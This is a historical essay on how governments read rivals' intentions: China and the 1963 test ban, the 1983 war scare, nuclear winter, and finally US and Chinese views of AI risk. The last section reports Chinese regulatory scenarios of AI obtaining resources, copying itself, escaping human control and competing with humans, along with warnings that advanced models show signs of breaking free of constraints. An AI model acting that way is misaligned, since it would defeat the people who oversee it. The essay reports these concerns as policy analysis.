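On July 31, 1963, a few days after negotiators finished the treaty, the Chinese government called it "a big fraud to fool the people of the world." It repeated its case in *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), a statement it issued on the day of China's first nuclear test. It argued that the treaty was an attempt to consolidate the monopoly of three nuclear powers and tie the hands of other countries, and that it had increased the American nuclear threat to China.

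Beijing made a much more ambitious proposal, under which every country would destroy its nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them. As first steps, countries would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil, create nuclear-free zones, stop transferring weapons or designs, and end all tests, including those underground. The proposal included no arrangements for inspection. Premier Zhou Enlai sent it to the world's heads of government, and Peking Review (1963) printed his letter.

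The proposal resembles Gromyko's in 1946. In both cases, a country without a bomb called for everyone to give up nuclear weapons while it was developing its own, and asked its main rival for concessions that the rival was sure to refuse. China wanted foreign bases dismantled when it had none and the United States had them across Asia and Europe. The Chinese government risked little by later saying that it would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had accepted a total ban, though that may have been true.

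The American government dismissed China's accusation in similar terms. In August, Radio Peking said the treaty was meant "to bind China hand and foot", and that the Americans and Soviets were colluding to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. A State Department spokesman called this a propaganda attempt to hide China's unpopular rejection of the treaty, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

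### How far did Washington aim the treaty at China?

Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the "primary purpose" of the test-ban talks was to "halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists." He expected China to be one of America's main enemies from the late 1960s on, and thought the Soviets would also want to use a treaty to put pressure on China. The next day, W. Averell Harriman, one of his senior diplomats, wrote to him that Washington and Moscow could together force China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear facilities.

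Officials discussed how they might do it. In April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from propaganda and sabotage to air attacks and a nuclear strike on a selected target, but considered open military force unrealistic. At a White House meeting on the test ban in June, someone raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites. Glenn Seaborg, then chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded this in his diary. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) points out that the official published record of the meeting omits it.

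Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the treaty, and on July 15 instructed him to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was also to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant an attack. On July 31, the day Beijing called the treaty a fraud, a Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb China's nuclear facilities with conventional weapons.

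Khrushchev wouldn't discuss it. He told Harriman that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons, because the countries that lacked them shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson doubt that he could have said much else, since plotting with the United States against another communist state would have been politically untenable. But Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate on an emotional issue.

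The Chinese were therefore right about an important American aim, and the State Department's denial was misleading. Their charge of collusion was less accurate, because although Moscow and Washington both hoped that the treaty would embarrass China, Khrushchev rejected the joint action that Kennedy wanted. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that there was no serious planning behind the discussions of attacking China. But Burr and Richelson found that officials had drawn up contingency plans and explored commando raids with Taiwan, and that Bundy himself had taken a leading part.

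There were also reasons for the treaty besides China. The campaign for a test ban began over concern about fallout, years before Kennedy took office. Kennedy also worried about Israel and other countries getting nuclear weapons, and said in March 1963 that 15 to 25 nations might have them in the 1970s. The treaty was a weak way to stop China, because it did not bind a country that refused to sign. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that it would prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought it worth trying.

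Kennedy's fear of a Chinese bomb seems to have been sincere, because he expressed it in private as well as in public, but it may have been excessive. In a 1963 report that Kennedy probably never saw, the State Department planner Robert Johnson concluded that a nuclear China would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American weapons could reach China but China's could not reach the United States, so he thought Beijing would probably use its bombs only if it came under serious attack. Johnson expected more trouble from the political effect on China's neighbors.

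### Less fallout and a protected lead

The treaty greatly reduced the danger that had started the campaign. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, all stopped testing in the atmosphere. China and France never signed. China carried out 22 more atmospheric tests after its first, and France carried out 50. People in China benefited from the end of American and Soviet fallout even though their government had denounced the treaty.

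The treaty also favored the countries that were already ahead, because they routinely kept improving their weapons by testing underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Slower spread was good for anyone who feared a world with more nuclear powers, but it also held back countries that wanted to become one.

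A proposal can therefore reduce a real danger and preserve a lead at the same time. The treaty could do this without anyone deceiving China. The United States and the Soviet Union could replace the tests they gave up with another type, but China would have had to give up atmospheric tests before it had a bomb. A Chinese leader could have believed every warning about fallout and still refused to sign.

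## Did Washington mistake real Soviet fear for propaganda?

Governments in 1946 and 1963 had argued over why a rival made a proposal, but from the mid-1970s American officials argued over what Soviet leaders believed. They said that nuclear war would be a disaster, and by 1983 they were also saying that the United States was preparing for one. Either Soviet leaders meant it and Washington was frightening a nuclear power, or they didn't and were probably trying to keep new American missiles out of Europe.

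### Did Soviet leaders think they could win a nuclear war?

In 1976, the CIA gave a group of outside critics, known as Team B, its secret evidence on Soviet forces and let them write a competing estimate. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the group. One member told the broadcaster WGBH that the team had found a Soviet "war-fighting strategy" and a buildup of forces to carry it out. Pipes made the case publicly in a July 1977 *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a ...". That October, he said at a Harvard dinner that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported.

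Soviet leaders publicly denied that anyone could win a nuclear war. Leonid Brezhnev called such a war "unwinnable" and "madness", and in 1982 he promised that his country would not use nuclear weapons first, according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. People who agreed with Pipes could discount these statements. An article from the Hoover Institution argues that from the late 1960s Moscow worked hard to convince Americans that it thought about nuclear war as they did, while Soviet officers recorded their own views in mostly classified writings. On that view, reassurance was part of the deception, so no public statement could count in Moscow's favor, much as no Soviet concession could improve Dulles's opinion of the country.

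The Carter administration at first rejected Team B's conclusion. But the team member told WGBH that a panel appointed by Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reached a similar conclusion within a couple of years, and that Carter then issued a new directive on nuclear strategy.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected interviews conducted after the Cold War with former Soviet officers, military analysts and weapons specialists. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the interviews show that Soviet leaders recognized that nuclear war would be catastrophic even while they supported preparations to fight one. History News Network recounts that a general who attended one exercise remembered Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push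 a button and checked with his defense minister that it was definitely an exercise.

Retired officers had reasons to make their former leaders look sensible. If they were telling the truth, Team B correctly described the Soviet preparations but misjudged the belief behind them. A leader who expects to win a nuclear war will prepare to fight one, but so will a leader who dreads it and thinks that readiness will deter an attack. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* took roughly this position, saying that the Soviets wanted to be able to survive and defeat their main enemy if deterrence failed, and hoped that these preparations would help prevent the war.

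### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

In 1981, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began looking systematically for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It called the project RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB at the time, succeeded Brezhnev as Soviet leader in November 1982.

The signs KGB officers were to look for eventually included unusually full parking lots at the White House, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock, according to Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a Soviet computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had declined to 45 percent of American power.

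Much of what the West learned about RYAN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He never believed an attack was coming, but he said KGB posts abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. He also said some reports from the London post in the summer of 1983 may have increased the alarm in Moscow.

In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders practiced moving from conventional to nuclear war. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and they could reach Moscow in five or six minutes, according to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*. The Soviets also knew that an exercise could hide an attack, because they had used one as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

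Some features of the exercise were new. Commanders tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and crews taxied aircraft carrying realistic dummy warheads out of their hangars. Able Archer ended a larger series of exercises, in which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 radio-silent flights. But the White House kept President Reagan and other senior officials out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

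Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, later described what he knew in a memorandum, which State Department historians printed in an *Editorial Note*. The order in East Germany was to arm one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment and have it ready within 30 minutes. If the order covered the whole Soviet force there, it applied to at least 108 aircraft. Perroots's commander asked whether to raise American readiness in response, and Perroots advised against it. In December he saw a report that the Soviet air army in Poland had also prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known earlier what he later found out.

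### The verdict of May 1984

CIA's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984) considered whether the Soviets had really been afraid. The American intelligence analysts believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They thought the talk of war was meant mainly to discredit American policies and stir up "peace" pressures abroad.

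The analysts had reasons for this view. The Soviet Union had not put its forces as a whole on a war footing. Its diplomats were uncompromising but did not sound frightened. It had also let possible provocations pass, such as when one of its tankers hit a mine off Nicaragua in March 1984. But the analysts admitted that they didn't have enough information about the mindset of Soviet leaders, how the Kremlin made policy, or how the Soviets interpreted American exercises, all of which they needed to know to be sure.

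Moscow had reason to talk of war whether or not it was afraid, so the analysts had to rely on the absence of war preparations. That evidence was useful only if they knew how a frightened Soviet government would act. It might mobilize, or it might avoid anything that could provoke the attack it feared.

They also thought it "quite possible" that official propaganda had made the Soviet military and security services anxious. If so, a campaign that began as manipulation had caused real fear among the people who monitored radar and armed aircraft.

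Some American officials suspected a ploy even when the warning came from an ally. The British ambassador, Oliver Wright, warned the State Department about the danger of the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. The department's intelligence bureau prepared a skeptical account designed to "discourage the British". Jones and colleagues report that some in Washington suspected the British Foreign Office of using the episode to make Reagan tone down his rhetoric and delay the missiles.

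### The review of 1990

Perroots raised the matter again when he retired in 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on the work of the intelligence agencies, reexamined it. Its staff read hundreds of documents and did more than 75 interviews. The board finished its secret report in February 1990, and the government released it in 2015. The board found "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and concluded that the president had received assessments that understated the risk.

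The board and the analysts of 1984 mostly disagreed about the meaning of the same events.

| What the Soviets did | Explanation in the 1984 estimates | Explanation in the 1990 review |
|---|---|---|
| Armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland | A counterexercise; alerting only some air units showed that Moscow did not expect an attack | At least some forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike |
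| Told KGB posts to look for signs of a first strike | War propaganda had "reverberated" through the security services | The leaders' fear may have been real |
| Stopped lending army trucks for the harvest | In line with long-standing plans | One of several preparations for a nuclear war |

The board acknowledged that its criticism drew on information the analysts of 1984 did not have. Gordievsky had fled to Britain in 1985 and brought KGB documents with him. But the board mainly criticized the analysts' reasoning. It said they had settled on one explanation, explained away the facts that did not fit it, and never told the president what would follow if they were wrong.

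Perroots suggested moving NATO's exercise away from the Soviet holiday on November 7. Soviet aircraft stayed on the ground for the holiday anyway, so American observers had found it hard to tell a day off from an alert. Moving the exercise was an easy precaution, and it was worth taking even if the Soviets were probably bluffing. If an analyst in 1984 saw only a 5 percent chance that Soviet leaders feared an attack under cover of an exercise, the analyst could correctly report that they probably didn't. But that would still leave a 5 percent chance that NATO would hold its next exercise while the Soviet government was thinking of striking first.

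### The case that there was no war scare

Miles argues that the board was wrong about the fear as well. Most earlier writers had relied on Western documents and on Gordievsky, but Miles used archives from across the former Soviet bloc. The archives show that in the autumn of 1983 RYAN was still a research project on using computers to analyze intelligence. Its designers didn't settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, thought RYAN was a "burdensome waste of time".

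The Soviet bloc also knew a good deal about Able Archer. In a report written before the exercise, the East German military described the scenario and said it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, met four days after the exercise and discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member, later said the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention.

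Miles's most striking evidence is his claim that the alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved on to the simulated use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. The American accounts fit this timing less well. The board found that the Soviets suspended most flights until November 10, and Perroots remembered photographs from about November 9 showing fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base.

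Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, found Miles's account of RYAN convincing but pointed out that an uneventful exercise shows little about how the two sides would have behaved in a worse crisis. He thought a false alarm that September might be more revealing. When a Soviet satellite system signaled that American missiles were on their way, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning. His superiors accepted his judgment at once, which suggests they weren't expecting an attack.

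The KGB's archives in Moscow remain mostly closed, and nearly every witness had a motive to slant their account. Gordievsky's story raised his standing in the West, as a Soviet marshal complained. Soviet generals may not have wanted to admit that a routine exercise had alarmed them. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* describes Soviet documents that support the view that the fear was real, including warnings at Politburo level about the risk of war from NATO's exercises that autumn. The State Department's historians concluded that the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear".

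### Fear of an attack and fear of falling behind

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate fear of an imminent attack from other fears. In July 1981, Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted military superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". He was speaking privately to an ally, so he had little reason to perform for a Western audience. Two years later he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation.

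Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, similarly wrote in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years, but not overly nervous about an immediate clash. The May 1984 estimate also said that the American buildup had caused "serious concern in the Kremlin" and could make Soviet leaders more willing to take risks.

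Washington was therefore probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in November 1983, though it was more confident than its evidence justified. Those leaders feared a danger that would develop more slowly, and they exaggerated it in public for political effect. Americans who heard only the exaggeration could easily conclude that the leaders weren't really afraid.

Reagan seems to have both dismissed Soviet fear and taken it seriously. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, in which case Americans could not let it bother them, or faking fear to sway Americans, in which case Americans should be even readier to ignore it. Evidence about whether the fear was real could not have mattered to someone who reasoned this way. But a week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were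 "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them that nobody intended it. In June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet preparations, he called the events "really scary".

McFarlane denied that the war scare changed Reagan's policy, which he said had always been to build up strength first and negotiate later. Torigian thinks Reagan sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed the war scare was real. If Miles and Torigian are both right, Reagan overestimated how frightened the Soviets had been, and relations improved partly as a result.

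### Was the freeze movement Moscow's work?

The "peace" pressures that the analysts mentioned included the American nuclear freeze movement, which in the early 1980s called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Reagan said in 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate it, a charge much like claims today that foreign money is behind critics of AI.

The FBI reported in 1983 that the Soviets had tried to influence the nuclear freeze movement, partly through the American Communist Party and groups linked to it, but did not believe they controlled or manipulated the movement. Moscow had an obvious reason to help, because a freeze would have kept the Pershing missiles out of Europe, but Americans who feared nuclear war had their own reason to march.

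### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, the American scientists Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a new warning about nuclear war in *Science*. In their paper, nicknamed TTAPS after their initials, they argued that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter", even in countries far from the fighting. In many of their simulations of a war with several thousand megatons, light fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land dropped to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could have large effects if the bombs fell on cities.

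The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it couldn't show how winds and ocean warmth would moderate the cold. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov reached similar conclusions the same year using a coarse three-dimensional model. But they had adapted it from an American model and made similar assumptions about the smoke, so their agreement with TTAPS was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

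If the nuclear winter theory was correct, a country that destroyed its enemy in a first strike might starve even if nobody fired back. Each side would then have a reason to hold back, whatever the other did. But people who accepted the danger could draw other conclusions from it. A 1985 report to the Pentagon warned that nuclear winter might make attacking the enemy's command centers more attractive, because that would take far fewer warheads than attacking its missile forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

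### Propaganda about a danger that may be real

In December 1984, American intelligence agencies examined Moscow's interest in the theory in a secret assessment, CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). The analysts thought they understood Soviet research on the subject fairly well, partly because they had questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. They also knew what Soviet leaders were saying in public, but they wrote that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were unknown (The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*). They then listed possible signs of growing concern.

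Analysts were more careful this time than they had been in May. They separated what Soviet leaders said from what those leaders believed, and decided in advance what real concern might look like.

Sergei Tretyakov, a former KGB officer who defected in 2000, later told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had promoted the theory of nuclear winter in the West to stop the Pershing missiles. His claim has little support. He was a junior officer at most in the early 1980s and was repeating what he had learned inside the KGB, and no documents have emerged to confirm it. The theory also has a well-documented Western origin. In 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, and members of the TTAPS group had previously studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars. The timing also fits his claim poorly, since West Germany's parliament approved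 the missiles a month before the TTAPS paper appeared.

Even if Tretyakov was right, the KGB's involvement would not make the theory false. A propagandist has good reason to use a real danger, because people who check the claim will find that it is true.

Some American critics suspected the scientists' motives. Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who had opposed a test ban, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) said the way the results were publicized fit "disguised political purposes" better than honest inquiry. Sagan had described them in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about two months before the scientific paper came out. He did hope to change nuclear policy, but Teller and his laboratory stood to benefit from more spending on weapons, so judging the theory by people's motives would have meant distrusting both sides.

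The American government did not treat the theory of nuclear winter as mere propaganda. A Defense Nuclear Agency briefing in February 1984 referred to "atmospheric trauma", and Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022). In 1988, an interagency study projected severe disruption of food production.

### Where the science stands

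Scientists corrected the most extreme predictions by comparing models, independently of any discoveries about the KGB. In 1986, the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. They judged the apocalyptic version of the theory extremely improbable, though they still expected serious harm to agriculture. Andrew Ross notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that the large studies of the period softened the worst forecasts but still concluded that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling.

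Researchers returned to the subject in 2007 with better models. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths, mostly from famine. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories have questioned whether the cooling would be so severe. As in the 1980s, scientists' views tend to vary with where they work. Ross largely sides with the university researchers and faults the laboratories for not working with them, but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

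The independent review that Congress requested, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the dispute. The committee set out four scenarios for future research, ranging from a single detonation to a war with 2,000 warheads, but did no modeling of its own. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than exist today.

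Scientists on both sides largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet. Rain washes out low-lying soot within days or weeks, but soot can remain in the stratosphere for years. The scientists disagree about how much would get that high, which depends on how much of a modern city would burn, what kind of smoke it would make, and whether the fires would be intense enough to lift the smoke above the rain. The committee recommended measuring real fires in the field and systematically comparing models, which scientists could do and check whatever they thought of one another's politics.

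## Do Americans and Chinese see the dangers of AI differently?

American and Chinese officials came to their first government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss different dangers. The Americans concentrated on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticized American restrictions on their AI industry, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A few months later, the United States organized a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

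This account is second-hand, and the complaints come from one side. But it describes each government raising a harm that the other was causing. They could have done this even if they privately agreed about the danger of losing control of AI, so the Geneva talks are weak evidence that they saw that danger differently.

Statements to audiences at home are better evidence, provided the speakers have similar jobs. Differences between a frightened researcher in San Francisco and a security minister in Beijing mostly reflect their jobs rather than their countries.

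### Safety, control and speed

Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that Americans weigh speed against safety, while the Chinese weigh it against control. Americans argue about how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China, the main concern is whether the spread of AI will weaken the Communist Party's control over information, data and social order.

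"Speed" also means something different in China, where the government cares about how quickly people adopt AI as well as how quickly models improve. Its "AI+" plan aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Lee divides parts of the Chinese state into those that favor control and those that favor speed, while admitting that the fit is imperfect. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, favor control. The state planning agency and the industry ministry favor speed, although the industry ministry also helped issue rules on labeling AI-generated content. Chinese companies usually worry less about how capable AI might become than about breaking a rule on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their business.

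The two debates are easy to confuse because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An American might call preventing accidents with a model "AI safety" and protecting it from thieves "AI security", but a Chinese official can use *anquan* for both, and for the security of the regime. A translator who always chooses "safety" may make a censorship rule sound like a precaution against runaway AI, while one who always chooses "security" may make such a precaution sound like censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

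Chinese officials also use a more specific word, *shikong* (失控), which means "loss of control". What they write about *shikong* is better evidence of whether they worry about runaway AI than how often they mention *anquan*. President Xi Jinping often uses the phrase "human control", but this is less helpful because, as Lee points out, it is unclear "whose control" is meant.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

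Lee's clearest evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published on September 13, 2026 in a magazine linked to the Cyberspace Administration. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese finance website, sets out his six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumors and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
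3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by giving it to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI restrict other countries' access to technology in the name of national security.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions disrupt the way society is governed, while laws lag behind.
6. AI changes how countries fight wars.

None of these is loss of control, and the essay does not mention human extinction, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more Chinese technology, but did not suggest slowing down.

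Most of the dangers on Chen's list are things an adversary might do to China. Only the disruption of social governance would largely remain if China had no enemies or rivals. Most of these dangers are therefore not shared, and the list includes little that the United States and China could fight together.

The order of Chen's risks is good evidence of what his ministry cares about but weaker evidence of what worries Chinese leaders most, because a state security minister's job is to look for adversaries. The head of an American intelligence agency would probably also start with foreign influence and hacking, and nobody would take that list as the view of the whole American government.

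### Chinese regulators on runaway AI

Other Chinese officials have written about loss of control for years. In September 2024, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Cyberspace Administration oversaw, included it as a scenario. The drafters could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that this was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

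The third version came out in September 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that its drafters wrote that AI had already shown a "self-accelerating trend" and called for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. Two years earlier, they had described such a trend only as a possibility they could not exclude.

Thorbecke notes that China also released this version in English and thinks it was clearly aimed at Western readers, so a skeptic could call it diplomacy. It is harder to say that of the guidelines on AI agents that Chinese regulators issued in May 2026, because those impose work on China's own companies. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

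Party leaders have raised the subject too. In 2024, the public safety section of a major Party decision called for a system to supervise AI safety. An expert interviewed by China Media Project said this was the first time such a high-level document had directly referred to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content control. In July 2026, Xi said in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, explained that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting it in shackles.

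Lee accepts that loss of control appears in Chinese policy, but argues that the people who worry about it have far less power than the security and industrial ministries. China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes supports her view. It is a coalition of existing organizations with limited resources, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how the coalition emerged and the domestic obstacles it faces.

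So the documents refute a simple version of Lee's thesis, that Chinese officials care only about political control, but not her actual claim about priorities. A better test would be what regulators are willing to give up for each of the two concerns. Chinese developers already change their products to satisfy censors. If a regulator delayed a popular model because it might escape its operators, that would be strong evidence that Lee's account was out of date.

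### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing Yuan first discussed deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan wrote, AI might develop goals different from those humans expect and even threaten human survival.

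An intelligence explosion usually means AI improving itself, becoming better at improving itself, and so advancing faster and faster. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers take the essay's term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely as an "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing might have meant only rapid progress. But the rest of the sentence, about goals that diverge from human expectations and a threat to survival, is just as serious in either translation.

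The more important dispute is whether the essay marks a change of policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. His *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) had already described safety as rising on Beijing's list of priorities while remaining tied to competition with other countries. Others may read the essay as the journal's own view. The journal's website reprinted the warning on November 27, in *Qiushi*'s *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The editors evidently didn't regret it, but a reprint by the same journal isn't independent evidence of a policy change.

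Publishing the warning in the Party's main theory journal was newer than the warning itself. The expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website had already mentioned threats to human survival. In July, Zhong (2026) had written in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, on *Qiushi*'s own website, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. But a regulator's commentary reaches specialists, while officials across the country learn from the journal what they can safely say. The essay may therefore matter even if no policy has changed, because an official who wants to raise the danger can now quote it.

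Qing proposed mostly familiar remedies. He or she called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, and for more open sharing of safety technology. Qing opposed export controls and did not call for slower development. Because rivalry made a broad agreement unlikely, Qing suggested that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who thought that extinction was a remote possibility and that the powers did not trust each other might start there, though someone who thought extinction was close probably would not.

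### Who raises the alarm in each country

In the United States, the most frightening warnings have come from AI companies and their employees. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Evan Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts but agreed with Coxon about the danger, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic also warned investors of such dangers in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

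President Trump was much less worried. On September 21, he insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026). The next day, he told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). But on September 29 his government obtained a voluntary safety agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By November 20 he was speaking of "joint guardrails" with China, so his view may have been changing.

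Congress had not passed a general law on AI when Geopolitechs discussed the subject in May 2026. Chinese experts ask why a country without such a law should lead the conversation on AI safety. Americans answer that California has its own law on frontier models and that federal rules, such as those on consumer protection, already apply to AI. The lack of a general federal law is poor evidence of what members of Congress believe, because a legislature can fail to act on a danger that many of its members take seriously.

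In China, the pattern is nearly the reverse. Regulators have published scenarios of runaway AI, while company leaders have said less. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026), Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the industry, reviewed the essays on AI risk that the heads of American laboratories had written since 2024 and concluded that China was not producing the same kind.

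| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National leadership | Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe in September 2026, then spoke of joint guardrails in November | Xi says AI must stay under human control, and regulators have described loss of control since 2024 |
| AI companies | Some leaders and employees warn publicly of extinction | Leaders discuss some risks but rarely warn of extinction |
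| Support for a slowdown | Some company leaders, but not the president | Neither the government nor, in public, the main companies |

Americans disagree among themselves about the dangers of AI at least as much as the two countries disagree with each other. Hubinger and Trump disagree more about the danger than Trump and Xi do about how to respond to it, since both presidents want to keep developing AI quickly. What Chinese regulators have written about whether AI could escape control is closer to Hubinger's view than to Trump's, although they have not published a probability.

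Disagreements inside China are harder to see. An American researcher can resign and denounce his employer to millions of people, while a Chinese researcher who did so would risk far more. Chinese companies also do safety work they don't advertise. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, signed the international safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Silence from a Chinese laboratory is therefore weak evidence that its staff aren't worried.

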